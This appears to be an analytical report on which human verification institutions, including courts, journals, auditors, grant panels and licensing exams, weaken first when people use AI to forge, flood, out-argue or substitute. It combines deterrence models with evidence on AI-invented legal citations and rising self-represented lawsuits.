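# Which Human Verification Institutions Weaken First Against AI-Equipped Adversaries

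## What do courts, journals, auditors, panels and examiners check, and how can AI be used against them?

A verification institution is a body with a set procedure for deciding whether a claim, a document or a person deserves trust. Courts assess disputed accounts of events, scientific journals assess research, and auditors assess companies' financial statements. Expert panels assess proposals that compete for public money, and licensing examiners assess people who want to practise medicine, law or another regulated trade. Everyone else relies on the results because hardly anyone can repeat the checks.

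These procedures developed when deception was hard work. Faking a set of invoices or a plausible legal brief took skill, time or paid help, which was enough to deter most people. AI has removed much of that effort. By late 2026 the strongest models write expert-level text in many fields and produce realistic images and audio. They also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, including jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI will affect some checks more than others because they relied much more heavily on deception being difficult.

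### The five procedures

Courts take in written argument, documents, recordings and live testimony. A judge decides, sometimes with a jury, but the opposing party does much of the checking. It can inspect the evidence, question witnesses and hire its own experts. Of the five institutions, only courts have a built-in interested opponent, meaning a party with its own reason and means to expose a false submission. Even in court there may be no such opponent, for instance when a defendant never responds. Judges have limited time. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) shows 678 new filings for each federal district judgeship in the year to June 2026. The median civil case closed in 6.9 months, and those that reached trial took a median of 33.7 months. Penalties can be heavy. In England, they range from public criticism and costs orders to two years in prison for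 contempt of court, according to the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025). Deliberately perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

A journal editor looks at each manuscript first and can reject it immediately (a desk rejection). The remaining papers go to outside researchers, usually two or more, who review them voluntarily and without pay, according to Pellicori's *The Growing Demand for Peer Review*. LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific sinkhole*, found that reviewers spent a median of four hours on a first review and two on a revised version. These figures are rough because they were self-reported in a survey that respondents passed on to one another, but *The Peer Review Process* gives a similar average of six hours. Most of the 12 to 14 weeks that review takes in medicine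 and natural science is therefore waiting. Part of that time is spent finding reviewers, who accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). A reviewer may be the author's rival but, unlike an opposing party in court, is not trying to win a case, and seldom has time to reanalyze the data. An author whose fraud is discovered before publication may lose only that submission. After publication, the journal can retract the paper, and the author's employer may open a misconduct inquiry.

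Auditors check a company's financial statements against the records behind them, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. A team from an outside accounting firm tests a sample of these, doing much of the work in the weeks around the company's year end, and then gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material error or fraud. The company pays the auditor and also supplies most of the documents. Auditors can get around this through direct confirmation, which means getting a fact from an independent source, such as the bank, rather than from the company. No opponent with an interest in finding errors takes part in the audit. Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and whistleblowers sometimes play this role from outside, often years late. Executives who fake accounts risk prosecution for fraud, and in the United States wilfully certifying false ones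 can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Expert panels vary, but the grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, are a well-documented example. According to 27 UNIHTED's unofficial guide, *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, some 25,000 volunteer experts review more than 80,000 applications a year and receive $200 per meeting day. Three reviewers get each application about six weeks before the panel meets, and the panel can agree to skip discussion of the weaker half, according to Marshfield Clinic Research Institute's *What Happens to Your Grant Application?*. The rest get 10 to 15 minutes each. An older guide for applicants, NIH's *First-Level Peer Review*, says that probably only two people will have read the application carefully. Rival applicants, who would have good reason to look for faults in it, never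 see it. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* warns its staff that researchers who submit fabricated citations or other misleading AI output face a misconduct review and may lose the award.

A licensing exam checks a person. Supervisors confirm the candidate's identity and watch for cheating, either in a test centre or over a webcam, and examiners or software mark the answers. It typically lasts between a few hours and a few days. Nobody in the room has a strong interest in exposing a cheat, because the future patients and clients who would be harmed are not there. Candidates who get caught lose their score and often the right to sit the exam again for some period, and a licensing board can refuse or withdraw the licence.

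### Four ways to attack them

An AI-equipped adversary is someone who knowingly uses AI to get a false claim, document or qualification accepted. They can do this in four main ways.

Forgery means presenting a fabricated or altered document, recording or dataset as real. For example, a company might show its auditor an AI-generated invoice for a sale that never happened. Auditors are probably the most exposed to forgery, because much of their evidence comes from the company they are auditing, which may have something to hide. Courts also receive forged recordings and documents, but the opposing side has a reason to challenge them. Journals can receive invented datasets.

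Flooding means submitting more material than the checkers can examine properly, whether or not anyone intends to overload them. In the Federal Register (2025), NIH announced a yearly limit on applications per lead researcher after finding evidence that AI tools had let researchers submit more than 40 distinct applications. It acknowledged that heavy submitters account for a fairly small share of the total, so the limit does little about a general rise in applications. Such a rise is still plausible. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* puts the cost of the process at about 13% of the money applied for, and applicants bear the vast majority of it. The work of applying has limited how many applications reach the panel, and a large part of that work is drafting, which AI can speed up.

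Journals look most exposed to flooding, since submitting is often free and reviewers can decline. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals on the submission platform ScholarOne received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth was fastest (81%) at the smallest journals, which have the least staff to screen papers. Dahl, who runs the platform, cautions that the data cannot separate low-effort AI papers from honest growth in research.

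Out-arguing is winning a judgment by persuasive skill when the evidence does not support it. For example, an AI system could help a project with weak preliminary results by drafting a proposal that anticipates each objection the three assigned reviewers are likely to raise. Panels are the natural target because most members will have only skimmed the application, the discussion is short, and members are partly judging the quality of a written case. Experiments are needed to measure how well AI persuades people who know the subject.

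The last attack is substitution, in which an AI or another person does work meant to show a candidate's own ability. For example, a nursing candidate might take an exam at home and submit an AI's answers. Substitution mainly threatens licensing exams, which exist only to show the candidate's ability. AI models have been able to pass some of these exams for years. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) cites a finding that GPT-4, a model from March 2023, scored above the pass mark of every US jurisdiction on a simulated bar exam. Because AI can answer difficult questions, exams now rely on supervision to prevent substitution.

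### Adversaries and careless users

Most of the early cases that reached the public involved careless users, who pass on AI errors without knowing it, rather than adversaries. In a typical example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, gets back convincing references to cases that do not exist, and files them without looking them up.

English law treats dishonest and careless lawyers differently. The High Court of Justice explained that for contempt, a person must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, and negligence is not enough. Careless lawyers can still face costs orders and a referral to their regulator. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a lawyer was dishonest or careless. In one of the two disputes before the court, a barrister had cited a nonexistent housing case under a reference number that belongs to a case about a charity's business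 rates. The court concluded that she had either put in fake citations deliberately or used AI and then denied it untruthfully, according to Edge (2025), a barrister who appeared in the case. It found that either would meet the threshold for contempt proceedings, but chose not to start them and sent the matter back to her regulator.

Dahl makes a similar distinction in publishing. Someone who buys from a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated or mass-produced research papers or authorship of them, has to find a vendor, pay, and know that this is wrong. An author who lets a chatbot draft the text and misses an invented reference has done none of that. Dahl thinks such carelessness does more damage to research than bad intent, because so many more people will fall into it. The submission figures do not test this judgment, but it seems reasonable as far as volume goes.

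Careless users don't try to hide their errors, and anyone who looks up an invented citation will find that it doesn't exist. An adversary would check the citations first and put the lie somewhere harder to look up. The catch rate (the share of false submissions that a check detects) should therefore be much higher for careless errors than for deliberate fakes. The many cases of lawyers caught with invented citations don't show that courts would catch a competent forger, or that many forgers are trying. For flooding, intent doesn't matter, because a reviewer loses the same four hours to a worthless manuscript whether or not its author meant to waste them.

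### Four measures of weakening

An institution can weaken in four ways, and they do not always move together.

- It makes more false acceptances, passing things that are false. This is the failure people worry about most and also the hardest to count, because a successful fake stays out of the statistics.
- It makes more false rejections, turning away things that are genuine. An honest author whose style happens to trigger an AI detector is an example.
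- Its decisions take longer.
- It gives up a procedure altogether, for a time or for good.

Tightening a check to prevent false acceptances often raises the second and third measures, so a low number of known fakes doesn't by itself show that an institution is working well.

The best-known example of a procedure given up comes from outside the five institutions. *Clarkesworld* is an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories and accepts them from anyone. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people selling get-rich-quick advice online began to list the magazine as a place to send its output. In mid-February 2023 the editor, Neil Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, reported that 38% of that month's submissions had ended in a ban for plagiarism or machine writing. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he closed the door. By then the month had brought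 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, he told NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), and he expected to reach double the usual total by the end of it. (Shah and Levy put the surge at five times the usual number, which Clarke's own count does not support.)

The machine-written stories were bad, and Clarke said rejecting them was simple. He says the magazine has never published one. The procedure broke down purely because of the volume, with no known false acceptances. The obvious remedies also had drawbacks. In Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), Clarke said that detectors were unreliable and that a submission fee would shut out too many real authors.

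The magazine reopened in March 2023 with software Clarke wrote to move suspicious stories into a separate queue. Only he reads that queue, which takes a good deal of his time, while the other readers handle the main one. He bans an author only when he is certain. A genuine story sent to the wrong queue waits a few hours to a couple of weeks longer, and the magazine has published some of these. Clarke says the system has since withstood much worse surges than the one that closed the magazine.

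It is less clear whether that holds. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* argues that editors and tools are unlikely to remain able to tell human from machine writing, and that magazines wanting only human work will have to rely on authors they already trust. The latest figures partly support this. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that monthly submissions, excluding those that led to bans, rose by roughly 130 in 2025, and that the number of stories Clarke suspected of AI help but could not be sure about also rose. He rejects these doubtful stories and flags their authors. None came close to acceptance, but if some were honest work, those rejections are errors that nobody will count. The extra checking has also forced him to shelve the short submission periods he used to run for stories in other languages.

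Similarly, Cohen announced that SocArXiv, a server where social scientists post papers before peer review, had paused new papers about AI after record submissions and a large volume of AI-generated ones. A magazine or a server can do this because nobody has a right to have their work considered. US federal courts, as Shah and Levy point out, cannot refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can add judges. The district courts have 677 judgeships, the same number as in 2021. Filings rose by 19% in the year to June 2026, although the total is still slightly below that of 2021. A court under the same pressure as SocArXiv would have to delay cases or give each one less attention.

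## Why does cheaper deception weaken some checks more than others?

Whether a false submission pays depends on what it costs to produce (c), the gain if it gets through (G), the penalty if it fails (S) and the catch rate (q). A deceiver who gets nothing for a failed attempt comes out ahead on average when

(1 − q)G − qS > c

The left side is the gain times the chance of success, minus the penalty times the chance of failure. To make deception unprofitable on average, a check needs a catch rate above (G − c)/(G + S).

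As an invented example, suppose a forger gains 3,000 if a fake succeeds and loses 500 if it fails. If the fake also costs 1,000 to make, catching more than about 57% of fakes deters forgers, because the average attempt loses money. If AI cuts the cost of making a fake to 5, the catch rate must exceed about 86%. At an institution that catches 70% of fakes, the average attempt goes from losing 450 to making 545, even though the staff are as good at catching fakes as before. To get back to break-even without catching more fakes, the institution would have to raise the penalty from 500 to about 1,280.

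Most people wouldn't forge a document however easy it became, and those who would seldom know how often forgeries are caught, so the inequality is only a guide to whether forgery is likely to rise or fall.

This reasoning descends from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968 that treats crime as an economic choice. On this account, people offend when they expect to gain more from crime than from spending their time on something else. Becker pointed out that harsh penalties can replace frequent convictions. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money.

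That trade is worse for verification institutions because a deceiver whose fake is rejected earns nothing and also incurs the penalty, whereas Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted. With the numbers above, raising the catch rate by a tenth (from 70% to 77%) reduces the expected profit seven times as much as raising the penalty by a tenth.

Penalties still matter because they determine how much an institution relied on production cost before deception became cheaper. The table keeps the gain at 3,000 and varies the penalty.

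| Penalty | Catch rate needed when a fake costs 1,000 | Catch rate needed when a fake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 57% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 25% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 13% |

Cheap production makes deterrence practically impossible if there is no penalty, but makes little difference if the penalty is very heavy. A heavy penalty is only tolerable, though, if the check rarely accuses honest people. If it wrongly fails 5% of them, a penalty of 20,000 costs an honest submitter 1,000 on average, a third of what they hoped to gain.

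Cheaper forgery also matters less when the gain from fraud is large. For a fraud worth 1 million with a penalty of 1 million, the catch rate needed to deter it is about 50% whether the fake costs 1,000 or 5, so the price of forging a few documents was never much of a deterrent. AI helps this fraudster only by making the fake more convincing, which lowers the actual catch rate, q. Cheaper production by itself mostly attracts people with less to gain.

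### When effort stops separating good work from bad

Many checks rely on a visible feature, such as careful writing, that usually goes with good work because it is hard to produce. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that this is reasonable only if the feature is easier to acquire for the people the checker wants to find than for everyone else, because otherwise everyone will acquire it or nobody will.

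In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell which is which. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers a half, in money, time and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. The weaker workers won't get the education if the requirement is above 1 unit, because it would cost them more than the extra pay. The stronger workers will get it as long as the requirement is below 2 units. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even if the education teaches them nothing useful.

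Suppose a new tool cuts the weaker workers' cost to a half as well. Both groups then face the same choice, so the employer learns nothing from education. If the tool instead makes education ten times cheaper for both groups, education can still distinguish them, but only if the employer asks for between 10 and 20 units.

If a checker asks for more in a document, somebody has to read more. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this problem in peer review. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious each submission looks. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand ever larger projects to stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones, and reviewers have to check those projects. Separating the two groups equally well eventually takes more reviewer time than any fixed supply could provide. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge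 stops rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. In the model, easier production would not do this harm if the editor could see quality directly.

The best evidence that real signals lose value this way comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers bid for small jobs and send a short letter with each bid. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They had a language model score every letter from before ChatGPT's release and a sample of the later ones, mainly on how closely each letter fitted the job. They used the site's click records to estimate how long workers had spent on each application.

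Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the figure was $14.85. The early letters were useful because they reflected effort: workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Letters from the site's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, but the AI-written letters that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work in 2024, but employers could no longer judge it from the letter.

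Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is an extreme case, since the real letters kept more than half of their dollar value. Most of these applicants also weren't lying, so the study is evidence about signals rather than fraud.

On this site, AI helped weak applicants most, but that need not be true elsewhere. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to the writing tool improved letters most for people who had written poorly before. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest gains among weaker applicants, but mainly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast about his research, the economist Bo Cowgill says AI can either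 narrow or widen the differences between people. Spence's condition implies that the signal could become more informative if skilled people get more out of the tool than unskilled people do.

### How a flood feeds itself

The catch rate, treated as a fixed number so far, depends in practice on how long checkers spend on each item. If their total hours stay the same, doubling the number of submissions halves the time for each.

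Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a journal's reviewers have 1,200 hours a month for 300 manuscripts, or four hours each. They catch 80% of fakes in four hours, 67% in two and 50% in one. A fake costs 5 to make, and the gain and penalty are still 3,000 and 500. At first, 39 of the 300 manuscripts are fakes, and the monthly number of fakes rises by one for every increase of 5 in the expected profit per fake.

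Then AI speeds up honest writing, and 300 more honest manuscripts arrive each month. Reviewers now have two hours for each, so the catch rate drops to 67%. The expected profit on a fake rises from 195 to about 660, and the number of fakes rises to 132. Those fakes also take up reviewing time, which lowers the catch rate again and draws in more fakes. The process settles at about 723 manuscripts, 162 of them fake, with a catch rate of 62%. Reviewers used to let through about 8 fakes a month and now let through about 61, even though the fakes are no better than before.

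The total settles because each extra manuscript attracts less than half of another one. It may not settle if deceivers respond more strongly to profit. Suppose one more fake arrives for every unit of expected profit, and the journal starts with 105 honest manuscripts and 195 fakes. This balance is unstable because one extra manuscript attracts nearly two more fakes. The total then climbs to 1,600, where each manuscript gets 45 minutes and the catch rate is 43%. It stops there because so many manuscripts already share the hours that one more takes very little time from each of the others and attracts only about half of another fake.

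*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes a similar loop that needs no fraud. In the model, authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are and submit to a top journal only if the chance of acceptance makes submitting worthwhile. When reviews are accurate, authors with weaker papers mostly don't try. When submissions rise, editors must ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less suitable ones, so reviews become less accurate. A weak paper then has a better chance of being accepted, so more authors submit. The number of submissions and the accuracy of review eventually settle at levels consistent with each other, but the loop makes every increase in submissions larger than it would otherwise be, and a temporary surge takes longer to fade.

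Not every increase in submissions is harmful. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a model by Tan and colleagues in which more submissions improve a journal by giving it more to choose from, until it reaches a saturation point, after which they make it worse.

Bergstrom and Gross consider three ways to break the loop, which are rejecting more papers without review, raising the cost of submitting, and paying reviewers so that capacity can grow. But journals share reviewers, so a journal that sends out a doubtful paper bears only part of the burden of reviewing it, and probably rejects too few papers without review. Fees favour authors at rich institutions, and payment could put off people who review out of duty.

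Delay can also stop a flood, because some people give up when the wait gets long enough. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models this for journals and similar certifiers. In the model, delay brings submissions to a stable level as long as readers' trust in the journal stays fixed, though genuine authors are among those who leave. If the journal also endorses some junk, trust can fall, which gives genuine authors less reason to submit and raises the share of junk further. Past a certain amount of junk, the system tips suddenly into a stable collapse. In the inequality, G is then zero, and deception brings no benefit because acceptance is no longer worth anything.

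The Freelancer.com data suggest that checking capacity can grow, but by much less than the number of applications. After ChatGPT's release, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the number that employers seriously considered rose from about 12 to 17. A panel with a set meeting day has less room to expand its checking than an employer does.

### Does cheaper checking cancel this out?

The main objection is that AI also reduces the effort of checking, so the outcome depends on whether checking or deception gets easier faster. This is correct for the first flooding example. If AI lets reviewers do twice as much in an hour, 600 manuscripts get the same scrutiny as 300 did, and the number of fakes returns to 39. In Achim's model, better checking technology also increases both the supply of reviewer time and the amount of verified knowledge.

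Checkers are better placed to maintain deterrence than the race with deceivers makes it sound. Once a fake costs only 5, making it cheaper has little further effect, since a drop from 5 to zero raises the required catch rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Deceivers could still gain by making better fakes, but they already have nearly all the benefit of lower costs, while checking may still have a long way to improve.

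In the few measurements so far, the deceiver has the advantage. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking false news articles with AI agents cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the gap will widen, because computing power keeps making production cheaper while verification depends on scarce experts and on waiting for outcomes. *Schneier on Security* recommends using AI for defence but says it is unlikely ever to win outright.

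Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the number of items and what is at stake in each, not just on the ratio between the cost of faking and the cost of checking. If a fake costs a cent to generate and $1.69 to check, an auditor with a few hundred important documents can easily afford to check them all, but a website that receives millions of free posts may not be able to.

The effect also depends on what kind of checking the institution does. Bichler and Gopal separate testing a paper against a stated standard, which AI increasingly does at scale, from judging whether it is original and important, which takes the attention of experts who are accountable for the result. Looking up whether a court case exists and asking a bank whether an account holds the stated balance are both tasks of the first kind. AI can reduce the work these checks take, and a better-written fake doesn't change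 the answer. Whether AI helps a checker who has only the document is much less clear. Bichler and Gopal cite a trial at a journal founded by AI agents, in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. With so few papers, that result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The objection therefore holds for some checks but not others, and comparing the two average costs is too coarse a way to predict which institutions will weaken.

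### Features that should predict early weakening

Five features follow from the model. They are predictions, and the evidence from each institution may contradict them.

- Entry is free and anonymous. Free entry leaves production cost as the only price of an attempt. Anonymity removes most of the penalty, because a banned person can come back under another name. If a failed attempt costs only 5, even a 90% catch rate means an average outlay of just 50 per success. Limits per person can restore some of the cost. As *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) points out, an author with a limited number of slots gives up one paper's chance to submit another.
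- Checkers rely on how a document looks. AI is good at producing plausible text, and *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a reader can't establish reliability from the surface of a document. Polish also used to help editors decide quickly what deserved attention, so losing it wastes time as well as letting more fakes through.
- There is no interested opponent. An opponent brings extra checking hours, and usually brings more of them when more is at stake. Without one, the same few checkers have to cover everything.
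- Penalties are weak, or rarely enforced. These are the institutions for which production cost was doing most of the work.
- Checking capacity is fixed. This allows honest growth to lower the catch rate and start the feedback.

Journals have most of these features, so they should weaken early, mainly through the volume of submissions. Grant panels also have fixed capacity and no opponent, but their applicants have names and employers, which should slow the weakening.

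Courts can't turn cases away, so they should have trouble with volume too. Forgeries should succeed most often when the other side doesn't appear. AI should lead to few additional attempts to deceive auditors, because the penalties are heavy and large frauds were already worth the effort, but fakes may be harder to spot when an auditor relies on the company's own documents. Licensing exams check identity at the door, and in the model their vulnerability depends almost entirely on whether supervision works, especially over a webcam.

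Some results would count against the model. If courts accept as many forgeries in contested cases as in undefended ones, opponents matter less than the model implies. If journals that charge for submissions or cap them are flooded as badly as those that do neither, fees and caps also matter less than it implies.

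## How are courts coping with invented citations and AI-drafted filings?

Lawyers in the United States, England and other common-law countries support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, which courts often have to follow. An invented citation is easy to expose, since the other side can look the case up and has a reason to. In one federal case in New York, opposing lawyers discovered that an attorney had filed false citations generated by AI. The judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the attorney to pay those lawyers nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

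Some AI citation errors take more work to find than invented cases. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts citation errors into five kinds. A database lookup will find two of them, a case that doesn't exist and a reference number that belongs to a different case. To find the other three, which are a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a real case that doesn't support the argument, someone has to get the opinion and read it.

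The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them and told the court. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the passenger's lawyers, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The fine was $5,000.

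### How common are invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of these cases since April 2025. It held a little over 1,200 in April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By late November the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

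Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. The 50 most recent decisions in a late January 2026 version of Charlotin's database give a rough idea of the split: 30 concerned self-represented people, 18 concerned lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It omits cases where nobody looked the citation up or the judge ignored it without comment, so its total can't show what share of invented citations courts catch. The database also leans towards the United States, where court records are easier to get. A British barrister's tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

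The number of new cases grew very quickly at first but now seems to be falling. When the database held 712 decisions, about 90% dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Charlotin has logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Some of this drop is probably due to delay, because he adds decisions as he finds them and has had less time to find the recent ones.

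Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Such cases are few relative to court caseloads. US federal courts alone receive nearly 250,000 civil cases a year, not counting prisoners' cases, while the busiest quarter in his worldwide count had fewer than 500 decisions about invented material.

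The decline could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to notice. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the court added that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Legal research tools that draw on real case databases still make such mistakes. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in these tools. If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, Charlotin's count will fall faster than the number of errors.

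### Have penalties helped?

The largest penalties are now much heavier than the one in *Mata*. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be a record. In Canada, a lawyer who used invented citations had to pay Ontario's legal regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert said no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered a higher amount, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Many fines are still small. A Delaware judge recently issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

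Courts have suspended some lawyers, usually after they lied about what they had done. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended one for six months over an AI-tainted brief and false statements about his use of AI. The immigration courts then suspended him too (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI*). In November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and had committed other violations, including neglecting clients (Court News Ohio, 2026, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*). Evasive answers also counted against the lawyer in the Fifth Circuit's February case, who had to pay $2,500 (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*).

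Courts punish self-represented people more lightly. New York's state judges dealt with at least 13 cases in a year, six of them involving people without lawyers, and did not fine the non-lawyers heavily, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Courts were similarly lenient in Charlotin's January list, where 15 of the 30 self-represented people received a warning, one paid a $500 fine and another had to pay costs.

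Penalties probably don't explain much of the recent decline. The number of cases was still rising in April, after the Oregon order and nearly three years of publicity about *Mata*. Fines can deter careless users only by making them check their citations, and many self-represented people will bring one case in their lives and may never hear about them. Penalties have probably made more difference to lawyers, who risk losing their licences. A faster drop among lawyers than among self-represented people would support this, but the quarterly totals don't separate the two groups.

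Courts are also trying rules. Florida now requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. The duty is clear, but enforcing it still depends on someone noticing violations.

### When judges rely on invented authority

Judges have put invented material into their own rulings. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court adopted a lawyer's proposed order without realising that it cited bogus cases, according to Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. Judges with heavy caseloads often ask lawyers to draft orders for them to sign. Charlotin's database attributes four invented cases in one Indian dispute to a judge. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges, within weeks of each other, withdrew rulings that contained fabricated information, according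 to The Washington Times (2025).

One of the two was Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who on 20 July 2025 temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and quoted four phrases that appear nowhere in the law. The order also cited statements from four people who, the Fifth Circuit later wrote, "may not even exist".

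The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. He refused to restore the first version and called its inaccuracies "clerical". The corrected order still cited a nonexistent case, which the local news site Mississippi Today had questioned that same month. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, on an early draft, and that the draft had reached the docket without the usual review.

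In October 2026, 15 months after the first order, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the longer-lasting order that Wingate had since issued and sent the case to a different judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The state had spotted the problem almost immediately, but its lawyers first had to ask the judge who had made the errors to correct them. The appeals court said it was "lucky" to have the original order, which remained in the file only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

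### More people are suing without a lawyer

AI also helps people write filings that cite real law. There are so many of these filings that they may take up more of the courts' time than invented citations do.

Shah and Levy looked for this effect in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented person on at least one side. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, the year ChatGPT appeared, but rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The yearly number of such cases averaged about 23,000 up to 2022 and has since reached 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

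Almost all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits. Cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Shah and Levy also divided lawsuits into simple and complex types by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple types, such as civil rights and foreclosure cases, and barely moved in the complex ones, such as patent cases. In all but six states, self-represented people filed more cases in 2025 than in the state's busiest year before AI.

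Self-represented cases also generate more paperwork. Every motion, response, order or scheduled hearing adds an entry to the docket. By spring 2025, these cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the rest of the increase implies about 87% more cases per court. Entries also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, so both groups seem to be writing more.

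To check whether AI was writing complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit), Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 filed in each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. The sample has too few complaints by self-represented people relative to those by lawyers, so the true share is higher if self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do.

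The courts have not visibly slowed down. Self-represented cases were as likely to finish within 180 days as before the pandemic. Among those that finished in that time, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. Shah and Levy found little sign of the weaker cases they had expected easier drafting to bring in.

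A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), compared complaints that look AI-written with those that don't. It found a similar rise in self-representation, from 11.3% of plaintiffs to 16.9%, but this isn't independent evidence of the increase because its 2.8 million federal filings come from much the same records as the first study. The new information comes from the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented people in civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on federal statutes.

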